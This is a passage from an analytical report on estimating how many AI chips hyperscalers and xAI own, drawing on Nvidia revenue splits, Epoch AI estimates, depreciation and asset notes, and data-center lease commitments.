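The figures for single quarters fit less well. In the April 2025 quarter, large cloud providers supposedly accounted for just under 50 percent of revenue without Meta, yet the Hyperscale category, which should include both them and Meta, accounts for only 45 percent. Either Nvidia's older "large cloud providers" label covered more companies than the four Epoch AI assumed, or Nvidia has since changed its estimates of who the final buyers were. Epoch AI relied on the older label for most of 2025, so its quarterly totals are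 less reliable than its total for the year.

The August revision reclassified one customer as Hyperscale, which moved $8.4 billion into that category for the January 2026 quarter alone. An analyst who divided the new total among the usual five companies would overestimate their chips for that quarter by 25 percent.

Nvidia did not name the company and gave a change in the company's business model as the reason. The investor Gene Munster took the company to be SpaceX (Benzinga, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI and now rents out computing power (Fortune, 2026). The amounts fit that guess. The difference between the two versions shows that the company bought $6.1 billion of equipment in the year to January 2025, and Pilz and colleagues put the hardware of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025.

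If Munster is right, the revision also provides a rare check on Epoch AI's figure for a single owner. xAI's purchases from February 2024 to October 2025 add up to $15.9 billion. If $7 billion of that paid for the first 200,000 chips, each equal to one H100, and the rest bought GB200s at $50,000 each, the total would be about 650,000 H100e. Epoch AI credits xAI with about 550,000 at the end of 2025, by which time the company had spent up to another $8.4 billion. Epoch AI's estimate may therefore be much too low. It is based on data centers already running, and Epoch AI warns that this usually understates what xAI owns.

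### Shares for each company

To divide the hyperscalers' total, Epoch AI starts from two sets of estimates for 2024. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3 percent, Amazon at 7.5 percent and Alphabet at 5.6 percent. The research firm Omdia estimated chip counts of 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

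Epoch AI scaled Omdia's numbers so that the five companies together made up 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue. It chose that figure to be consistent with Bloomberg's, so the two totals can't be used to check each other. In both sources, though, Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta, and Amazon bought somewhat more than Google.

Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates and divided by 0.88, because the data-center business brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue. It had no new estimates of this kind for 2025, so it adjusted the 2024 shares until they fitted the other evidence.

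| Company | Share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Share of data-center revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI made some of these changes to match Nvidia's statements. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had 37 percent in 2024, and Oracle presumably had less than 8 percent, so the four large cloud companies had less than 45 percent. Nvidia put them at about 50 percent for most of 2025, so Epoch AI raised the shares of Oracle, Amazon and Google to make up the difference. It also raised Meta's share to keep the Nvidia spending of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle near a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1, in line with their capex. For the January 2026 quarter, it lowered every company's share until the total was 53 percent.

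In January 2024, Meta said it would buy 340,000 GPUs that year from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million of them. If Meta carried out its plan, which it never confirmed, it bought about 12.5 percent of the total, a little above the 11 percent in the table.

### Correcting for discounts

Because hyperscalers pay less per chip, a given share of revenue buys them a larger share of the chips. Let p be the price other customers pay, d the hyperscalers' discount and h the hyperscalers' share of all chips sold. The average price is

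h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

A hyperscaler pays p(1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips a hyperscaler gets for each dollar, relative to the average:

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

Epoch AI sets h at 0.5 and, following SemiAnalysis, d between 5 and 10 percent. The multiplier is then 0.975 / 0.95, or about 1.03, at a 5 percent discount and 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, at a 10 percent discount. If Nvidia sold a million chips and Microsoft accounted for 21 percent of the revenue, Microsoft would have received 216,000 to 222,000 chips, compared with 210,000 if chips were divided by revenue share alone.

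Nvidia's "about 50 percent" is a share of revenue, while h is a share of chips, but converting one to the other changes the result by less than half a percent. The size of the discount matters far more. If hyperscalers paid a third less than everyone else, the correction factor would be 1.25. The estimate of other customers' chips also has to be multiplied by 1 − hd, or the total will exceed what Nvidia sold.

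### Direct customers in Nvidia's filings

Nvidia's regulatory filings state the share of revenue that came from each of its largest customers, which seems like better evidence than an analyst's estimate. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that three unnamed direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the six months to July 2026. Nvidia (2026) reports revenue of $177.8 billion for that period, so the three customers paid Nvidia about $28 billion, $27 billion and $23 billion.

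These numbers can't be reliably matched to Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, because direct customers are often server makers, such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro. A hyperscaler that took 15 percent of Nvidia's output through three server makers, 5 percent from each, might not appear on the list of large direct customers, while a server maker that supplied dozens of cloud companies could be at the top.

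Nvidia's revenue figures by country have the same problem, because they are based on where its direct customers have their headquarters. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for about 20 percent of revenue in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of their data-center purchases were for final customers in the United States and Europe.

Nvidia also uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate how much it sells to "indirect" customers, who buy through these intermediaries. Epoch AI presumes that the hyperscaler percentages are based on the same estimates, because so much hardware passes through server makers that direct sales to hyperscalers could hardly make up half of revenue. If so, the total that Epoch AI divides among the five companies is partly Nvidia's estimate.

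### Sold chips and running chips

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer. A server maker may then have to build the chips into servers and ship them, and the owner has to install them and connect them to power. This deployment lag can last weeks or months.

The lag would hardly matter for a fleet of constant size. For a growing fleet, the share of chips in operation is

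(1 + growth per quarter)^(−lag in quarters)

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that 16 million of these, or 80 percent, were running. This assumes a lag of one quarter and corresponds to growth of 25 percent a quarter in the total sold. With the same growth and a lag of two quarters, only 12.8 million, or 64 percent, would have been running. Epoch AI's estimates for Google are 5.0 million owned and 3.4 million in service, or 68 percent.

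Nvidia's sales have kept growing at about 20 percent a quarter, and the latest quarter accounts for almost a fifth of all its data-center revenue since February 2024. Many of the chips sold recently may not be running yet, so a company could honestly declare every chip it had running and still report far fewer than its purchases suggest. A declaration meant to be complete should list chips in storage and in transit separately.

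Ownership estimates also leave out Nvidia's inventory, which rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July. Accounting rules generally require companies to record inventory at cost, and Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so its finished chips could sell for several times their recorded value. Some of the inventory is probably parts and unfinished products.

These estimates assume that Nvidia's reported revenue is correct. In November 2026, US newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and its focus is unclear, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. If Nvidia had to correct the timing of some sales, analysts would mostly have to change the dates they assign to chips. If it had to remove sales altogether, they would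 also have to lower their estimates of the number of chips.

### Chips that cloud companies design themselves

Epoch AI does not need to split custom chips among buyers. It assigns all of Google's TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips to Amazon, though the number of chips is still uncertain. Meta and Microsoft make far fewer custom chips, and Epoch AI leaves these out, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands. AMD's GPUs do need to be split, but there is little evidence on how to do so. Omdia estimates that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 30 to 60 percent for Meta's share in 2025.

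The simple rule for TPUs fails when outsiders buy them. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, Google's design partner. NAND Research (2026) reports that Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of AI chips in 2026 and 3 gigawatts by 2027.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in the first gigawatt by assuming that each chip, with its share of the other computing equipment, draws about 1,700 watts. That gives roughly 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs Epoch AI expects for 2026. At 2.3 H100e each, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025. An analyst who still assigned every TPU to Google would overstate Google's holdings by that amount and show Anthropic owning almost no compute.

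These sales also make Broadcom's revenue harder to convert into chips. If the $21 billion bought only those 600,000 chips, Anthropic paid $35,000 per chip, while Google paid a little over $6,000 in 2025. Anthropic's orders may include complete systems, or more than one gigawatt. Dividing the $21 billion by Google's price would give 3.5 million chips.

Google's TPU sales add a risk of double counting. UncoverAlpha's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta Q1 earnings* describes these sales as deliveries to selected customers' data centers. A TPU that Google buys from Broadcom and resells will produce revenue at both companies. Broadcom's sale to Google belongs in a count of chips made, while Google's resale is needed only to identify the new owner.

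### Ownership at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published its results in April 2026. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from a press article about those results, reposted by longform.social.

| Owner | Computing capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million H100e |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million |
| Meta | 2.25 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million |
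| xAI | about 550,000 |

The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave, whose fleet Epoch AI estimates from the company's filings, was probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips.

Google's lead comes from its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates them at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The interval for Google's whole fleet is 4.3 to 5.9 million, so most of the uncertainty about Google's total comes from TPUs, which Nvidia's accounts do not cover.

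Epoch AI calculates these intervals by Monte Carlo sampling. In each run, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, such as the number of B300s Nvidia sold or Meta's share of them, and uses those values to calculate every company's holdings. After many runs, the main estimate is the median result, and the interval spans the 5th to 95th percentiles.

Two companies' estimated ranges can overlap without putting their ranking in doubt, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose Nvidia sold between 6 and 12 million H100e, of which Microsoft bought 21 percent and Meta 13 percent. Microsoft would have between 1.3 and 2.5 million and Meta between 0.8 and 1.6 million. The ranges overlap, but Microsoft would have more in every case, because both companies' numbers rise and fall with the same total.

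### Thin evidence after 2024

The method's main weakness is that nobody has published a new split by customer since Bloomberg did in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated its 2025 shares by adjusting the older ones. It acknowledges this and says its work is no substitute for the proprietary research that analysts sell.

Epoch AI argues that other evidence limits how far the shares could have moved. Nvidia continued to report the largest buyers' combined spending, and capital expenditure limits how much Microsoft and Meta could have bought. *The Information* reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's new Blackwell racks. A $10 billion order is about 5 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue, although the buyers canceled or delayed some of these orders. Epoch AI concludes that Amazon's and Google's shares are each unlikely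 to have fallen to 5 percent or risen to 15 percent.

This argument supports the combined total well but each company's figure less well, especially for Amazon and Google, whose Nvidia purchases are hard to infer from their capex. If Amazon's true share in 2025 was 12 percent and Google's 6 percent, instead of the estimated 9 percent each, Nvidia's totals would be the same. Both estimates would be wrong by about $6 billion of equipment, or roughly 300,000 H100e if all of it was GB200 racks.

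Buyers outside the Hyperscale category are even harder to trace. Epoch AI attributes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power to unnamed owners, probably mostly smaller cloud companies. Customers outside Hyperscale spent $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that these customers would make up roughly half of the data-center business, Fortune (2026) reports. A developer that wanted to conceal its computing power could rent it from one of the smaller cloud companies, and neither Nvidia's revenue nor any hyperscaler's capex would identify the developer.

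## What depreciation and asset notes show about the stock of servers

Capital expenditure shows what a company spent in a period, whereas a declaration of computing power should cover everything the company has, including chips it bought years ago. The best evidence on that stock is the note on property and equipment, which gives the original cost of the assets still on the company's books, sometimes with a separate line for servers. A few companies also report how much depreciation they charge on servers or GPUs, and an analyst can work back from that charge to what the equipment cost.

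### From depreciation to cost

Companies generally depreciate servers by the straight-line method, which means charging the same amount in every year of the useful life. An analyst who knew only that a rack's charge was $800,000 a year and its life five years could multiply them to recover its $4 million cost. For a whole fleet, the calculation is

gross cost in service ≈ annual depreciation × useful life

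The formula requires the useful life that the company uses in its accounts, even if the analyst thinks it is too long. The formula is approximate because depreciation stops at the end of the useful life, though the server may keep running, and because companies sometimes change the useful life of servers they already own.

Meta reports both the depreciation and the cost of its servers, so the formula can be checked against its accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta charged $4.38 billion of depreciation on servers and network assets, or $17.5 billion at an annual rate. It had raised the useful life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years, effective at the start of 2025 (Meta, 2025). According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, this useful life applies to most of the category, and Meta reported no material change in its accounting policies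 in early 2026. Multiplying the annual depreciation by 5.5 gives an estimated cost of $96.4 billion. The reported cost rose from $98.0 billion to $106.0 billion during the quarter, so the estimate is within 6 percent of the $102.0 billion average.

Timing could explain much of the gap. If most of the new servers entered service late in the quarter, the average cost in service was closer to $98 billion than to $102 billion. Fully depreciated servers would explain some of the rest, since they add to the reported cost but produce no depreciation.

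### A change in useful life

The formula is much less accurate for a year earlier. Meta's server depreciation of $2.63 billion in the first quarter of 2025 implies a cost of $57.9 billion. The actual cost was already $68.4 billion when the quarter began, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, so the estimate was at least 15 percent too low.

Meta had just lengthened the useful life of its servers from 5 years to 5.5. When a company does this, it spreads each server's remaining book value over the remaining years of the new life. A server that cost $100,000 and has been in use for four years of a five-year life has $20,000 left to depreciate. The change spreads that amount over 1.5 years instead of one, so the annual charge drops from $20,000 to about $13,300. Multiplying that charge by the new life of 5.5 years gives an estimated cost of about $73,000, which is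 about $27,000 too low.

Dividing $68.4 billion by 5.5 years instead of 5 would lower Meta's annual depreciation by $1.2 billion, but Meta expected the longer useful life to lower it by about $2.9 billion in 2025. The formula is therefore less reliable just after a company changes its useful lives. The error shrinks as new servers, which have the new life from the start, make up more of the fleet.

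Comparing the two quarters gives some idea of how much equipment Meta replaced. Annual depreciation rose by $7.0 billion, which over a 5.5-year useful life corresponds to $38.5 billion of new equipment. But the reported cost rose by no more than $33.6 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so may have replaced nearly or fully depreciated servers that Meta took off its books.

### Old servers and retirements

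Accumulated depreciation, also reported in the asset note, supports that figure. It is the total depreciation a company has charged so far on the assets it still has. Meta's was $57.3 billion at the start of 2026, and the company charged $5.7 billion on all its property and equipment in the first quarter. That would have brought the total to $63.0 billion, but Meta reported $61.5 billion. The $1.5 billion difference belonged to assets that Meta had sold, scrapped or otherwise removed, or about $6 billion a year at that rate.

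Meta does not say how much of this was servers. If nearly all of it was, and those servers were fully depreciated, Meta added about $9.4 billion of servers and network equipment during the quarter, compared with a net increase of $7.9 billion. An analyst who treats the change in the servers line as purchases will usually underestimate them.

Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* helps set an upper limit on how much old equipment Meta could still have. On a 5.5-year life, a server fully depreciated by March 2026 must have entered service by about September 2020. The servers and network assets Meta held at the end of 2020 had cost $20.5 billion, so fully depreciated equipment can make up at most about 19 percent of the 2026 total. The real share is probably much smaller, because Meta has been retiring equipment since then.

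For now, this old equipment hardly affects an estimate of Meta's AI computing power. It predates the H100 and nearly all of Meta's spending on recent AI chips, and at least 56 percent of the March 2026 total was added after the end of 2023. Around 2030, the GPUs Meta installed in 2024 will reach the end of their accounting life. If Meta keeps them running, an estimate based on depreciation will leave out hundreds of thousands of H100s.

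### Equipment that is not yet in service

Companies do not depreciate construction in progress, so the formula leaves out chips waiting for installation. Meta had $61.0 billion of construction in progress at the end of March 2026, or 24 percent of its gross property and equipment, up from 16 percent at the end of 2024. Meta does not separate servers from buildings in this figure. At $50,000 per GPU, Meta had about 122,000 GPUs waiting if AI servers made up a tenth of the total, and about 407,000 if they made up a third.

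Alphabet's share is similar. At the end of 2025 it had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, according to edgar.tools, or 23 percent of the total.

At SpaceX, construction in progress accounted for about 71 percent of the growth in gross property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. It tripled from $4.6 billion to $14.0 billion, while the cost of servers and networking equipment rose by only $1.2 billion, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock market listing. The increase in construction in progress includes rocket facilities as well as AI infrastructure. In the next quarter, SpaceX's AI business had capital expenditure of $15.8 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. An analyst who looked only at first-quarter depreciation or the servers line would have concluded that SpaceX had almost stopped buying chips.

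An inspector checking a company's chip declaration against its accounts can use the servers line if the declaration covers only running chips. If it covers every chip the company owns, including those not yet running, the inspector also needs a breakdown of construction in progress, which companies don't publish.

### From the servers line to a number of chips

Meta's servers line also includes ordinary servers and network equipment, so the simplest approach is to use its growth since AI purchases rose sharply. The line grew by $21.6 billion in 2024 and $29.6 billion in 2025. If the whole 2024 increase paid for H100s at $35,000 each, including all hardware, and the whole 2025 increase paid for GB200s at $50,000 each, Meta would have added about 616,000 H100e in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, or 2.1 million in total.

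Epoch AI's estimate of what Meta owned at the end of 2025 is slightly higher, at 2.25 million H100e, even though Meta must have spent some of the money on other equipment. Epoch AI counts chips from the time of sale, so its estimate probably includes many that were still in construction in progress. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 68 percent of the chips Google owned were in service. At the same share, Meta would have had about 1.5 million H100e in service, which would account for 72 percent of the increase in the servers line. That is a believable share for AI servers, though retirements and chips from before 2024 add further uncertainty.

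Recorded cost can also differ from the price of the hardware. SpaceX adds interest on construction projects ($169 million in 2025) to the cost of the assets and subtracts investment tax credits. It also received $1.2 billion of product rebates in the first quarter of 2026, when it paid $10.1 billion for property and equipment. If the rebates were for GPUs, SpaceX paid noticeably less per chip than the invoiced price.

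### How much detail companies give

Meta's separate figures for the cost and depreciation of servers are unusually helpful. The table compares them with the categories in other companies' filings for 2024 or 2025.

| Company | Narrowest category that includes AI servers | What else it includes | Useful life of servers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Servers and network assets | Ordinary servers, network equipment | 5.5 years for most |
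| Alphabet | Technical infrastructure | Data-center land and buildings | 6 years |
| Microsoft | Computer equipment and software | Office computers, software | Up to 6 years |
| Amazon | Equipment | Warehouse equipment | 6 years, reduced to 5 for some |
| Oracle | Computer, network, machinery and equipment | Ordinary servers, other machinery | Up to 6 years |
| SpaceX | Servers and networking equipment | Ordinary servers, network equipment | 5 to 6 years |

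Alphabet also says that servers and network equipment make up approximately 60 percent of its technical infrastructure. It gave the same rounded figure for 2024 and 2025, although its assets in service grew from $199.8 billion to $266.5 billion. If all of the 2025 assets were technical infrastructure, the servers and network equipment would have cost about $160 billion. The true figure is lower because the total also includes offices. If "approximately 60 percent" could mean 57 to 63 percent, rounding alone could put the estimate off by 5 percent in either direction, or up to $8 billion.

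The formula is of little use for Amazon because its equipment category combines servers with warehouse machinery. An analyst would have to guess the servers' share of that category before estimating how many of the servers contained AI chips.

### SpaceX's GPU depreciation

SpaceX's prospectus contains a rarer figure, the change in depreciation on GPUs alone. To explain why its AI business spent more on research and development in 2025, SpaceX cited a $1.673 billion increase in GPU depreciation. The implied increase in the cost of GPUs in service depends on their useful life:

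- four years: $6.7 billion
- five years: $8.4 billion
- six years: $10.0 billion

SpaceX depreciates servers and networking equipment over five to six years, so the four-year figure does not match its accounting. The remaining estimates range from $8.4 billion to $10.0 billion. At $35,000 each, the money would buy 239,000 to 287,000 H100s. At $50,000 each, it would buy 167,000 to 201,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 420,000 to 510,000 H100s.

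These figures compare the average for 2025 with the average for 2024, and SpaceX had many more GPUs at the end of 2025 than it had on average during the year. The cost of its servers and networking equipment rose by $15.8 billion between the two year-ends, from $6.9 billion to $22.7 billion. The midpoint, $14.8 billion, is a rough estimate of the 2025 average. Subtracting $8.4 billion to $10.0 billion leaves an average of $4.8 billion to $6.4 billion for 2024, which is plausible for a year that ended at $6.9 billion.

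The year-end figure is another reason to think Epoch AI's estimate of 550,000 H100e for xAI at the end of 2025 is too low. If a quarter of the $22.7 billion went on ordinary servers and other equipment, and $7 billion paid for the first 200,000 H100-class chips at Colossus, the remaining $10 billion would buy about 200,000 GB200s. xAI would then have roughly 700,000 H100e in service. The total would be smaller if SpaceX spent much of that $10 billion on older chips, which give less computing power per dollar.

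The same calculation gives too high a figure for the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX reported that GPU depreciation in research and development was $908 million higher than a year earlier. With a five-year useful life, this implies $18.2 billion more GPUs in service, but its servers and networking equipment could have grown by at most about $16.4 billion between the two quarters.

Depreciation for the whole AI business helps to explain the difference. Depreciation and amortization there rose by $722 million while amortization of intangible assets, nearly all of them from the social network X, fell by $93 million, so depreciation on physical assets rose by about $815 million. That is less than the $908 million increase reported for GPUs in research. Some older equipment may have become fully depreciated. SpaceX may also have moved GPUs from serving users to research, which would increase research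 depreciation without any new chips. Using $815 million instead of $908 million, a five-year life gives $16.3 billion, close to the increase in the servers line.

If SpaceX did move GPUs, its expense lines give a little information about how the chips were used. That information is only as reliable as the company's own allocation of costs, and it cannot distinguish one research project from another.

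### The dispute over useful lives

Useful lives matter much more to investors than to people counting chips, because a longer life lowers each year's depreciation and raises profit. Meta used lives of four to five years in 2023 and five years in 2024. Hudson Labs reports that Meta's 2025 change to its useful lives added $2.59 billion to net income, or $1.00 per share.

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by lengthening the accounting lives of chips that have a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

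Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long. It said A100s, which it launched in 2020, were still running at high utilization. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said his company had re-rented a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price when a contract ended. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, since customers will pay more for a chip that earns money for longer and lenders will lend more against it.

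The large cloud companies disagree about the useful life of servers. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate, while Amazon shortened its own from six years to five for some servers and networking equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. Alphabet also warns in the risk factors section (Item 1A) of its annual report that expected advances in technology could change the useful lives of its assets.

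Cutting the useful life of Meta's servers nearly in half, to three years, would raise annual depreciation from $17.5 billion to about $22.6 billion. The increase is limited because servers from before early 2023 would already be fully depreciated, leaving only the roughly $68 billion added since the end of 2022. The extra $5 billion is between 5 and 6 percent of Meta's operating income at its early 2026 rate, and it would grow quickly as equipment now recorded as construction in progress entered service.

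### Evidence from rental prices

Rental prices show how fast older chips lose value. Epoch AI reports that one-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s through 2024. At $2.20, an H100 rented out all year earns about $19,000, more than half of the $35,000 that the chip and its share of the other hardware cost. Electricity for the chip and its share of the server costs about 12 cents an hour, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the owner would earn more by running the chip than by switching it off even after a large further drop in rents.

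An owner short of power might replace chips that are still profitable. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of power for computing equipment can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of about 1,210 H100s. An operator with no spare electricity could therefore get 76 percent more computing power by replacing its H100s with GB200s. This is a reason to take Burry's argument seriously even though old chips still rent well.

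Long contracts also suggest that buyers expect chips to stay useful for more than three years. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus 1 data center, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Colossus had 200,000 chips by March 2025, which will be more than four years old when the contract ends.

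An analyst can't use the contract price to work out what a single old chip is worth. For 200,000 chips, it comes to about $8.60 per chip-hour, far more than the $3.30 at which a newer GB200 rented in August 2025. The deal may include chips that SpaceX added later, or Anthropic may have paid a high price to get a lot of capacity quickly.

### Which life matters for a chip count

The dispute is partly about which kind of chip life the accounts should reflect. A chip's accounting life is the period over which its owner depreciates it. Its physical life lasts until it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to switch it off or replace it.

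To convert depreciation into cost, an analyst needs the accounting life the company used. Meta calculated its annual charge using 5.5 years. Someone who agreed with Burry and multiplied that charge by three would estimate that Meta's servers had cost $53 billion, about half the amount in the asset note. This estimate would be wrong even if Burry were right about Meta's profits.

Economic life is useful for estimating how many chips are running, but checking whether a declaration is complete requires physical life, because retired chips may still work. A developer could declare that it had retired 50,000 H100s, remove them from its asset register and keep them in a warehouse. The servers line would fall as if the developer had scrapped the chips, but it could still train a model on them. An inspector would need evidence of what happened to each batch, such as a sales invoice or a certificate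 of destruction. Chips sold to another company would belong in that company's declaration.

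## What data-center leases show, and when they reach the balance sheet

Hyperscalers sign data-center leases years before the buildings are ready, so their lease notes give an early view of future computing capacity. By November 2026, the five hyperscalers had committed about $1.3 trillion to leases that had not started. Most of that money will pay for buildings and power rather than chips, but analysts can use the total to estimate how many chips the buildings could hold.

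### Building leases and cloud contracts

A lease gives the customer control of an identified asset, such as a particular building, whereas an ordinary cloud contract is for a service. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) reports $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of March 2026, for data centers, colocations (space in other companies' data centers) and some network infrastructure. It separately reports $237.7 billion of other non-cancelable commitments, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, network equipment, data centers and consumer hardware.

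A dollar of rent for a building corresponds to far more chips than a dollar of cloud spending. At $3.30 an hour, the 2025 price of a GB200, $1 billion a year is enough to rent about 35,000 GPUs, including the building, electricity and staff. At recent data-center rents of roughly $1.87 million per megawatt, the same amount leases enough space for about 256,000 GPUs, but the tenant still has to buy the GPUs and pay for electricity. The description of what a company is leasing matters because a contract that reserves a particular cluster of chips can also count as a lease. An analyst who mistook such a contract for a building lease would overestimate the number of chips about sevenfold.

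An analyst also has to avoid counting the same future capacity twice. Some of the servers Meta has ordered will go into the buildings it has leased, so the leases and the server orders partly cover the same capacity. Cloud capacity is additional, because it runs in the provider's buildings. Amazon's table of commitments already includes its uncommenced leases as one line (Sean, 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*), so adding them to the table's total would count them twice.

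Meta's non-cancelable commitments had almost doubled to $454.5 billion by the end of September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). A Chinese news report, 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026), puts Meta's future spending at about $825 billion by adding $355.7 billion of leases that have not yet commenced and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta must buy over five years. The cloud commitment falls if the provider sells the capacity to other customers, so Meta may never use some of it.

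### When a lease starts

A lease commences when the landlord makes the asset available to the tenant. For a data center, this usually means the building is finished and has power and cooling. In Sean's example, a company signs a lease in 2026 for a hall opening in 2029. The lease commences in 2029 and until then appears only in a note to the financial statements. The hall may still contain no chips when the lease commences, because the tenant generally buys and installs them after taking control of the building.

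Suppose a company leases a building with 100 megawatts of power for computing equipment for 15 years, at $187 million a year. Before the lease starts, the company includes the full $2.8 billion of payments in the notes to its financial statements. When the lease starts, it records a liability for the present value of those payments, about $1.94 billion at 5 percent interest, and a right-of-use asset of similar size.

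The yearly expense depends on the type of lease. If this is an operating lease, the company reports a level cost of $187 million a year. If it is a finance lease, the company reports $129 million a year of amortization, the equivalent of depreciation, plus interest that starts at about $97 million and falls as the company pays down the liability.

Discounting makes the note and the balance sheet hard to compare. In its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed $60.5 billion of future payments on finance leases that had already started but recorded a liability of $46.2 billion, 24 percent less. For operating leases, the reduction was 10 percent. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $28.0 billion of operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet. If discounting reduced its $182.9 billion of uncommenced leases by 24 percent, they would add about $140 billion, five times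 its existing operating lease liabilities.

### Microsoft's longer-lived buildings

A company's estimate of how long its buildings will last can change whether a lease is classified as a finance lease or an operating lease. Companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75 percent of the asset's remaining life. Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, effective July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. For a new building, this moved the 75 percent threshold from about 11 years to about 19. A 15-year lease that would have been a finance lease under the old estimate is an operating lease under the new one, unless it meets another test, such as payments worth nearly the full value of the building.

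Microsoft counts new finance leases as capex but not operating leases. The change therefore lowered its 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its underlying plans were largely the same, CFO Dive reports. The lower forecast does not reflect a cut in chip purchases.

The change may also partly explain why short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up a larger share of Microsoft's capex in July to September 2026, the first quarter under the new policy. If more data-center leases were operating leases, total capex would be smaller and the processors' share larger, even with the same number of processors. The change did not affect the dollar amount Microsoft spent on short-lived assets, so that amount is a better guide to its chip purchases.

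### From $231 billion to $1.3 trillion

Moody's calculated from the hyperscalers' filings that their uncommenced leases grew from $231 billion at the end of 2024 to $662 billion a year later, when they made up more than two-thirds of all the companies' future lease payments (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026). By mid-March 2026, the total for the largest cloud companies had passed $700 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). Sean used the latest filings available in November to calculate a total of about $1,304 billion for the five companies Moody's had covered.

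Microsoft's total rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion in June 2026. The trade publication BTW Media notes that some of the arrangements depend on contractual conditions, so Microsoft may not lease everything in the total.

Meta's total nearly doubled in six months, from $182.9 billion in March 2026 to $279.0 billion in June and $355.7 billion in September. Much of the $76.7 billion increase in the last quarter came from leases that Meta signed in July, which BTW Media reports were worth about $68 billion. By September the total also included leases of energy infrastructure, which provide no space for chips. Alphabet's total grew by 53 percent in its latest quarter, according to Sean, which was faster than Meta's.

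The change from one quarter to the next is a net figure:

change in uncommenced leases = new leases signed − leases that started ± revisions to existing leases

A fall in the total could therefore mean that a company had stopped signing leases or that its landlords had handed over many buildings. In the second case, lease liabilities on the balance sheet should rise at about the same time.

Longer leases can also make dollar totals grow faster than capacity. US data-center leases have historically run for 10 to 15 years, according to Moody's, while the leases Meta signed in July run for 18 to 20. At the same yearly rent, a 19-year lease on a building adds about 50 percent more to the total than a 12.5-year lease on the same building.

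### From dollars to megawatts and chips

An analyst can convert a lease total into a number of chips in three steps:

annual rent = total future payments ÷ lease term

megawatts = annual rent ÷ yearly rent per megawatt

chips that would fit = megawatts × chips per megawatt

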